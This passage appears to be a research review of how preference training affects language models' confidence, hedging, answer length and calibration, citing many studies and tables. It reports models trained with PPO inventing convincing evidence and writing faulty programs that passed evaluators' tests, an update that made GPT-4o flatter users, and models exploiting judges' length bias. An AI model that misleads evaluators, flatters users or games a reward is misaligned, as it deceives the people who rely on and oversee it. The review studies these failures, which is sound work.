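Part of this bias may be a preference for correct answers. In the same study, the researchers gave nine chat models exam questions, mostly with prompts that asked them to express how certain they were. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time, and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. If the preference data show a similar pattern, raters who cared only about accuracy would also reject hedged answers more often than confident ones. The comparison of chosen and rejected texts does not control for correctness.

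A mild bias can still have a large effect after training, by the same arithmetic as preference collapse. If raters choose a plain answer over the same answer with a hedge in 55% of comparisons, training to the RLHF optimum at β = 0.1 divides the odds of hedging by about 7.4. A model that hedged half of its answers before training would then hedge 12%.

The reward model can exaggerate the bias even before that. The researchers tested one from OpenAssistant, trained on the same four datasets, on answers to questions about capital cities that opened in different ways. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers that opened with an expression of certainty scored 0.82, and hedged answers scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, although the raters in the data preferred it only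 slightly. The gap may be smaller for ordinary replies, because these very short answers are unlike most of the training data.

GPT-3's base and instruction-tuned versions used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF version did the reverse, as one would expect from such rewards.

Plain statements can mislead users as much as explicit claims of certainty. In another experiment, participants saw a hard question about a capital city and the opening of an AI system's answer, then decided whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after an expression of certainty, and just as often after a plain opening such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. A model that stops hedging therefore sounds confident to users, even if it never claims to be certain.

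The researchers then had participants play 50 rounds and told them after each one whether they had decided correctly. In one version, the system was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, and after that its wording matched its accuracy. Participants decided correctly in 76% of the early rounds and 86% of the later ones. In another version, the system instead hedged five correct answers, and participants did worse at first (66%) but better later (98%). Overconfidence thus had a more lasting effect, although each version had only 25 participants.

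### Wrong answers that passed inspection

Raters can also reward wrong answers because the arguments for them are persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether PPO makes errors harder for people to detect. In one task, a Llama-2-7B model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7B DeepSeek model wrote short programs.

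For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a trial. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story available, and student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO.

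| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before → after PPO (%) | Wrong answers approved, before → after PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

People approved more answers after PPO, but the models were hardly more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so easier or harder questions can't explain the increase. The programmers also spent slightly longer on each program after PPO and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every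 test that the evaluator wrote. (With only two answers per story question, guessing gives 50% wrong judgements, so the evaluators were not much better than chance even before PPO.)

The story results are less convincing than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The language model usually received only the beginning of each story, and in about 86% to 88% of cases that was not enough to answer the question. When they ran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

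Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, but supplied the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They found that the code also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they did not repeat the programming experiment, the human evaluation or the training on judgements of arguments.

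In the original experiment, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could earn more reward mainly by being persuasive. The result still matters for tasks that raters or reward models can't check, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people when the relevant information is available.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

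One change in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The same kind of bias affected the tests before release. The update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and later called this the wrong decision.

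The case shows that optimising for approval can do harm in a widely used product, and that more approval data may not reveal the problem. It is weaker evidence about confidence, because a flattering model may agree with a user's doubts as readily as with their firm beliefs, and OpenAI published no calibration figures for the update. The company also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not report the effect of each.

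### Experts, time, tools and written criteria

Defenders of preference training can blame these faults on hurried raters who lack the means to check answers, rather than on learning from comparisons. The studies offer some support for this, but most measured the quality of the judgements, not the effect on a trained model.

Hosking and colleagues found almost five times as many factual errors in ordinary texts as their crowdworkers did, so careful experts could supply much better data. However, the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were still misled, although many were teachers, writers or editors and they earned twice as much for a correct judgement on a story question as for a wrong one.

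The story questions came with reliable answers because groups of three to five people had worked on them without a time limit, so people can judge such questions well under better conditions. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their results don't show how much of the rise in errors that raters approved would be prevented by a longer limit.

Chandna and colleagues' results suggest that access to the source matters a great deal, since accuracy reached 72% with the full stories and stayed near 50% without them. Both the language model and the reward model regained the text, so the experiment can't show how much each model's access contributed. Access doesn't help much if people don't use it. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers still missed most of the errors.

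Written criteria can make raters give more weight to the errors they notice. Some of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers went through a list of possible errors before they scored a text's overall quality. For these raters, almost every type of error was more strongly related to the overall score than it was for raters without the list. But criteria don't necessarily make raters notice more errors, since the crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive texts had the same kind of list. Criteria can also overcorrect, as the instruction to reward humility may have done with InstructGPT.

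When Wen and colleagues based the reward on the true answers, the model's accuracy rose and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This method requires answers that someone can verify, so it suits programming and maths better than advice or summaries.

### Overconfidence in coding agents

Even on programming tasks, recent models overestimate their success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 100 difficult software tasks to complete as agents, able to search files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Another copy of each model then estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after reviewing the finished code. The reviewing copy could read files but not run the tests.

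| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Average estimate after review (%) | AUROC before work began | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three estimates were far too high and barely separated successes from failures. They separated them no better after the model had seen the code, perhaps because plausible code raised its confidence. The differences between the two AUROC columns are small enough to be due to chance.

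Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad code, so the model was more cautious but no better at finding failures. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more for bad code than for good, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Asking for faults changes the verdict more reliably than it improves detection, much as written criteria do with human raters.

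Overconfidence also depended on when the researchers asked for an estimate. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through a task and 17% three quarters of the way through, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell at least as much on tasks that Claude went on to solve as on those it failed.

These figures can't show how much preference optimisation contributed, because Kaddour and colleagues tested finished models without comparing them to versions from before preference training. Such agents may also have had a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests. The reward for passing a test does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so this training could leave a model overconfident even if raters never favoured confident answers.

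## How much of the gain is longer answers

Preference-trained models tend to write longer answers than the instruction-tuned models they start from. If raters and automatic judges favour long answers, a model can win more comparisons by writing more, without being right more often. Early experiments with PPO suggest that much of its apparent benefit came from longer answers. Later tests that correct for length still find large gains in win rates, but these gains don't show that the models are more accurate.

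### Rewarding length alone

The best evidence for the critics is *A Long Way to Go*, in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and conversations in which a model had written deliberately better and worse replies (RLCD). Rewards and answer length rose on all three.

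To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each group. If short answers earn a reward of 1 and long ones earn 2, raising the share of long answers from 20% to 80% raises the average reward from 1.2 to 1.8, even though answers of a given length are no better than before. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. That figure is uncertain because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain remained.

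They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models simulating human raters compared each trained model's answers with the instruction-tuned model's on 500 prompts. The table also includes a method that requires no further training and takes the longest of eight answers from the instruction-tuned model.

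| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens after ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at similar length (%) | 2 | 53 | 27 |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Win rate, PPO rewarding only length (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Tokens, PPO rewarding only length | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, longest of eight (%) | 48 | 57 | 52 |
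| Tokens, longest of eight | 141 | 249 | 117 |

A reward that ignored the content of the answers produced win rates about as high as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did. This seriously weakens such win rates as evidence of better answers.

But the simulated raters did not judge answers by length alone. On WebGPT, the model trained for length produced answers only 18 tokens longer than the original model's and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest-of-eight method produced answers 41 tokens longer and won 48%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training led to longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but lower win rates. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with description instead.

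### Why preference training lengthens answers

One cause of longer answers is that the comparison data favours them. The preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. Even the smallest imbalance can have a large effect, by the same arithmetic as preference collapse. If a reward model learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, training to the RLHF optimum at β = 0.1 would raise a model's chance of writing the longer of two answers from 50% to 91%.

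Reward models can also learn length more easily than quality. The WebGPT reward model predicted the raters' choices 61.5% of the time, not much better than always picking the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by length, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. In all three datasets, the reward models' most confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer.

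Balancing worked much better on Stack. The resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO model's. So preference training can improve answers while shortening them, if the training comparisons contain something other than length that a reward model can learn.

DPO has a second source of length bias in its loss, because its implicit reward is β times the sum of the changes in log-probability of the answer's tokens. If every token's log-probability has risen by 0.01 and β is 0.1, the reward is 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 0.2 for a 200-token answer. The model can therefore widen the margin between a longer chosen answer and a shorter rejected one without learning anything about what makes the chosen answer better.

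The sum can also favour shorter answers. If each token's log-probability falls by 0.01, the longer answer gets the lower reward. The bias towards long answers arises because chosen answers tend to be longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length and proposes a correction that shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

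A simpler remedy is to replace the sum over tokens with an average. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, does this with β = 5. For a 100-token answer, that equals ordinary DPO with β = 0.05, so the large value doesn't mean the model stays closer to its starting point. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, uses the same kind of averaged loss for eight open models. Its description of DPO as inherently normalised for length is true only of the averaged version.

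SimPO also averages an answer's log-probability over its tokens. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, their Mistral model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model began to produce long, repetitive text.

### Length growth under DPO and a correction

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how far DPO exceeds the length bias in its training data. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 against 75.7 tokens for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. But the trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, and even longer with a smaller β.

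DPO's implicit reward explains part of this. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of its variation on the trained model's own answers. DPO apparently extended a weak pattern far beyond the lengths in its data, much as a language model exploits a separate reward model in RLHF.

The length correction subtracts α points from the reward for each token in an answer. In the DPO derivation, this adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the margin, where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

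With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 0.5 instead of 0, so its weight in the first training step falls from 0.50 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. Pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer therefore have more influence on training.

The correction made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rates, even though GPT-4, the judge, is known to favour long answers. Compared with ordinary DPO models whose answers had the same average length, the corrected models had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. On dialogue, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers had almost doubled in length. The corrected version kept improving and finished ahead with answers about half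 as long. Park and colleagues think ordinary DPO quickly learns to produce longer answers and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

In these experiments, much of what ordinary DPO learned was to write longer answers, but the comparisons also contained information about quality that a model could learn without writing more. The experiments cover only one small model and 256 test prompts per task.

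### Correcting win rates for length

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 Turbo baseline, and GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the researchers ask what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's past verdicts, in which the probability that model *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x* is

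$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The first two terms measure how good the models are overall, and the last part accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. In the middle, ℓ<sub>m</sub> and ℓ<sub>b</sub> are the lengths of the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of their difference, and φ measures how much length sways the judge. The tanh function flattens, so the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred.

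To correct the win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate. Suppose a model is somewhat worse than the baseline, with a quality difference of −0.4, but its answer is one standard deviation longer and φ is 1. If we ignore difficulty, the regression predicts that the model wins 59% of the time. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is 40%.

The correction changed the leaderboard of March 2024 considerably.

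| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Corrected win rate (%) | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | 5 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral with KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| Snorkel's Mistral with DPO, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |

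Both preference-trained Mistral models scored above Claude 3 Opus before the correction for length and about 10 points below it afterwards. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers, perhaps because they used AlpacaEval to guide their work.

The corrected score is also harder to manipulate. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its raw win rate from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%. The corrected rates were 51.6% and 41.9%. Across 38 models, the correction raised the score's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, although an increase of that size could be chance (*p* = 0.07).

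Any such correction risks removing real quality. If a model's answers are longer because they include a step that others leave out, the regression attributes some of the benefit of that step to length. The closer match with human rankings suggests that the correction removes more bias than quality. However, Arena voters may also prefer long answers, and a score that matches their rankings would then still contain some of that bias.

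### Gains that survive the correction

Defenders of preference training can cite Meng and colleagues, who reported raw and corrected win rates for models before and after DPO. The researchers instruction-tuned two of the four starting models on public data and used the developers' released versions of the other two.

| Starting model | Raw win rate, before → after DPO (%) | Corrected win rate, before → after DPO (%) | Corrected win rate after SimPO (%) |
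|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, tuned on public data | 6.2 → 12.5 | 8.4 → 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.7 → 24.9 | 17.1 → 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned on public data | 4.6 → 15.5 | 6.2 → 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.3 → 37.9 | 26.0 → 40.3 | 44.7 |

DPO raised the raw win rate by an average of 10.0 points and the corrected one by 10.7, so the correction did not reduce the gain at all. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO even shortened the answers slightly, from 1,899 to 1,837 characters. (That model may already have had preference training before its release, so its answers could have grown longer at that stage.)

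*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar result in a project to build a company's own language model. On a test of hard requests, DPO lengthened Qwen3-8B's average answer from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. The developers then switched to GRPO with a reward model, a length penalty and a KL penalty. The resulting model scored 86.0 on the same test with 1,220 tokens, while the instruction-tuned model scored 74.9 with 1,388. The GRPO model also scored slightly higher than a DPO model that used 2,010 tokens. Without either penalty, GRPO exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers.

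Longer answers therefore don't account for the whole gain. But Dubois and colleagues note that model judges also favour lists and their own output, and controlling for length corrects neither bias. After DPO, the largest Tülu 3 model gained far more on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 than on its other benchmarks, so much of that gain probably came from neither longer answers nor better accuracy.

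### Useful detail and padding

Another defence is that longer answers often deserve to win because they contain more information. An analysis by Hu and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), found that this is the main reason they win. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. When the extra text was filler, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 marked it down, while the other three favoured longer answers regardless of content.

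*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of padding more carefully. The researchers had GPT-4o make answers to 100 user questions wordier, then rewrite the wordy answers without the extra words, so that both versions being compared had been rewritten. Four reward models, three language models acting as judges, and three people per pair chose between the versions. The models preferred the wordy version 60.1% of the time. The researchers ran similar tests for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and across all five features the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

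On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' choices (0.36). The reward models had therefore learned to favour features that people mildly disliked when they saw them in isolation. These features are hard to distinguish from ones people value because the two occur together in the training data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with extra comparisons in which a wordy version of the rejected answer loses. The models' disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points for length, compared with 22.8 for vagueness, and rose by 4 to 5 points for flattery and lists. The repaired models' overall scores on a standard benchmark barely changed, but those scores are only a rough guide to how language models trained with them would behave.

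Newer reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had reward models choose between right and wrong solutions to school maths problems. An older model, based on DeBERTa, picked the right solution 83.7% of the time when it was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. The four newer models were more accurate when the right solution was concise. One of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, picked it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy. Adding a length penalty to such a model could worsen its bias against long solutions, at least in maths.

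### Verbosity in current models

Many released models write far more than a question requires. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 assistants on 304 prompts that need only a short reply, such as "What is the capital of Australia?". For each prompt, they wrote the shortest sufficient answer and counted the extra characters in the model's reply. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 29 more characters than "Canberra". The typical excess differed between models by a factor of ten or more. On vague prompts such as "help", some models guessed what the user wanted instead of asking, and on requests for a single command they added explanations and formatting.

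The test measures unnecessary length well but can't show its cause, because it compares finished models. Besides preference training, a model may have become wordy from its instruction-tuning examples or from training on reasoning, where extra tokens can help it reach the right answer. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that adding long written-out reasoning to the instruction-tuning data improved results in science and maths but also made the chat model ramble, second-guess itself and backtrack. The paper also suggests that its models differ in verbosity from Qwen 3 partly because Qwen 3 had reinforcement learning on reasoning before its general reinforcement learning.

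Longer answers can also come with mistakes. Borisov and colleagues describe research by Chiang and Lee (2024) on maths questions whose answers were already in the prompt. RLHF models often worked through unnecessary calculations and introduced errors. When GPT-4 judged the answers, it tended to rate long wrong ones above short right ones. Training on such judgements would make a model's answers longer and less accurate.

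### Length, confidence and trust

Length matters for calibration because people take longer answers, like confidently worded ones, to be more reliable. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people to estimate the chance that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o was correct. The researchers kept each answer the same but varied how long and how confident the explanation was. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third type, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

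People trusted the same answers more when the explanations were longer, however certain the wording sounded. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence had an average AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Most participants weren't experts in the subjects, so specialists might benefit more from a long explanation.

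In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, people's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.6, while the models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey. Steyvers and colleagues estimated that matching the wording to the model's probabilities would make people's confidence better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

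Borisov and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that models often use more words than necessary when they are uncertain, and that these wordy answers tend to be less accurate. Wordiness could therefore warn users of an error, if they knew to recognise it as a sign. Users who trust long answers more would instead be most confident in some of the answers they should check.

DPO also strengthens the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after SimPO, the latter similar to that of the instruction-tuned model. A developer who uses this average to flag doubtful answers would therefore be more likely to overlook long ones after DPO.

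Making answers shorter does not necessarily make a model better calibrated. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Without the penalty, the model's stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. With it, answers became shorter, but stated confidence rose and accuracy on TriviaQA fell, while scores on the multiple-choice MMLU exam didn't change.

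Lamparth and colleagues argue that when a model can no longer earn reward through length, training reinforces other features that the reward model scores highly, such as a confident tone. A length penalty may also cause the model to drop its hedges and reasoning first. The researchers repeated the training four times at each penalty, so the effect is unlikely to be chance, but they tested only one small model and two penalties, and a milder penalty might do less harm. They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference training and found too little reported evidence to rule out this kind of substitution in any of them. Developers who shorten a model's answers therefore need to remeasure its accuracy and confidence.

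## Whether training can keep models calibrated

Developers can also train models specifically to be calibrated. They need some indication of which answers are right, which researchers have taken from reward models, known answers and fact-checkers. Most of these methods lowered calibration error on the tests the researchers chose, usually with little loss of accuracy. However, some lowered a model's confidence without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones, and the gains often shrank on new kinds of question.

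### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues, who showed that reward models favour high confidence scores even on bad answers, propose two changes to RLHF that do not require known correct answers.

PPO-M retrains the reward model. The researchers took ordinary comparisons and made two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The reward model then learns to prefer the high score on the chosen answer and the low score on the rejected one:

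$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_w,\text{high}) - r(y_w,\text{low})\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(r(y_l,\text{low}) - r(y_l,\text{high})\bigr)$$

They used about 2,500 comparisons from each of 12 public datasets. Where the data included quality ratings, they kept only pairs whose ratings clearly differed. In maths data, two answers with similar ratings often reach the same result, so it would make no sense to reward doubt about one of them.

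PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. The training program removes the confidence score from an answer, has the reward model rate the rest, and compares that reward $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of past rewards. If *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

$$\hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Leng and colleagues set *w* to 2. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores 1 above the average gains 2 × 1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8, and one that scores 1 below it loses 0.8. If the stated confidence is 0.1, the first answer loses 0.8 and the second gains 0.8.

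A fluent but wrong answer can earn an above-average reward. The average also covers all requests, whereas comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same request. A correct answer could therefore count as a bad one if its request tends to get low rewards. Because the adjustment is linear in *s*, a model does best by stating full confidence when its expected reward is even narrowly above average, and no confidence when it is below, so it never gains by stating an intermediate value such as 70%.

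The table gives averages for Llama3-8B over the six tests with direct answers.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 51.5 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 54.1 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO with scores requested | 53.8 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Both methods made the models less overconfident, which reduced ECE, but AUROC stayed close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were wrong. On school maths without written reasoning, the PPO-C model was right 10% of the time, yet its confidence was still about 91%.

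CDPO adds the two confidence comparisons from PPO-M to the DPO loss. Leng and colleagues applied it to a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO. Across 12 comparisons, average ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.22 and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.63. But DPO on the same data without the confidence terms lowered ECE to 0.28, so more than half of the ECE improvement came from the extra data.

### A calibration term inside DPO

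DPO controls how probable one answer is relative to another but not how confident the model is overall. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, add a penalty on token confidence to the loss. At each position in an answer, let *c* be the probability of the model's most likely token and *z* the chance that this token is right. The penalty is

$$z(1-c) + (1-z)c,$$

the expected distance between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. "Right" here means that the token matches the training answer. The true *z* is unknown, so the researchers estimate it as σ(*p* − *p*′), where *p* is the probability of the matching token and *p*′ that of its strongest competitor. For rejected answers, they use 1 − *z* instead.

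The estimate of *z* is crude because the difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, which limits the estimate to between 0.27 and 0.73 even when the model is almost certainly right.

The penalty is also not a proper scoring rule. If a token has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 at a confidence of 1. Parikh and colleagues justify the penalty by proving that ECE cannot exceed it, but a lower penalty doesn't guarantee a lower ECE. In this example, raising the confidence from 0.7 to 1 lowers the penalty but increases ECE from 0 to 0.30.

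The method nevertheless helped in their tests of Qwen3-4B on five classification and multiple-choice datasets. Average ECE was 25.0% after DPO and 21.2% with the penalty, while accuracy rose from 70.0% to 70.5%. A version with cross-entropy in place of the absolute distance did slightly worse, at 22.1%, perhaps because the estimate of *z* is so rough. (CATTO also beat temperature scaling, but in that comparison the temperature changed the models' accuracy. Rescaling the confidence alone can't do that, so this was not a fair test of it.)

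An ECE of 21% is still high. The better evidence for CATTO comes from using confidence to choose between answers. Parikh and colleagues had each model write eight answers per question and kept the most confident. Average accuracy was 66.5% for the DPO model, lower than with a single ordinary answer, and 76.2% for the CATTO model, almost 6 points higher than with a single answer. The CATTO model's confidence therefore helped identify correct answers, even though the penalty has no sound theoretical optimum.

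### Pairs that differ only in confidence

In ordinary preference data, the chosen answer may be more accurate, longer, friendlier and more assertive all at once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, built pairs in which only the confidence differs. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a passage about a person, place or other subject.
2. GPT-4o checks each sentence against web pages about the subject and gives it a score from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy.
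3. The chosen answer is the passage with these scores attached as the model's confidence. The rejected answer is the same passage with a random wrong score after each sentence.
4. After some instruction tuning on the chosen answers to teach the format, the model trains on the pairs with ordinary DPO.

The first sentence has the same probability in both answers, so it cancels out of the DPO margin. Later sentences nearly cancel too, though they follow different scores. Training therefore acts mostly on the scores. A drawback is that every wrong score is equally likely to appear in the rejected answer, so if a sentence deserves a 9, the pairs don't show that 8 is a better guess than 0.

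Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset of subjects from real chatbot conversations, then tested it on biographies from another dataset. Calibration error, measured with a version of ECE that allows for partly correct sentences, was 6.1% after DPO and 26.1% in a copy that instead had more supervised training on the chosen answers. The rank correlation between confidence and factual accuracy was also higher with DPO, at 0.67 against 0.59.

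This result bears on the dispute over which training stage causes overconfidence. DPO made Tülu 3 and Zephyr overconfident, but here the same loss improved calibration more than supervised training did. Its effect on calibration therefore depends heavily on what the preference pairs compare.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to individual claims. The model first lists the claims to include in its answer, with a confidence for each. An automatic checker compares the claims with search results, and a larger language model rewrites the confidence and the reasoning behind it. Supported claims get a confidence above 0.8, unsupported ones close to 0, and unclear ones about 0.5. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewritten version. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewards true claims but is not applied to the tokens that express confidence.

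The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The row for the original model uses its token confidence, and all the other rows use stated confidence.

| Test and stage | Claims correct (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, before DPO | 78.1 | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| FactBench, after DPO | 82.5 | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| FactBench, final model | 84.4 | 0.136 | 0.667 |
| Biographies, original model | 45.7 | 0.124 | 0.691 |
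| Biographies, before DPO | 49.2 | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Biographies, after DPO | 64.7 | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Biographies, final model | 65.9 | 0.189 | 0.676 |

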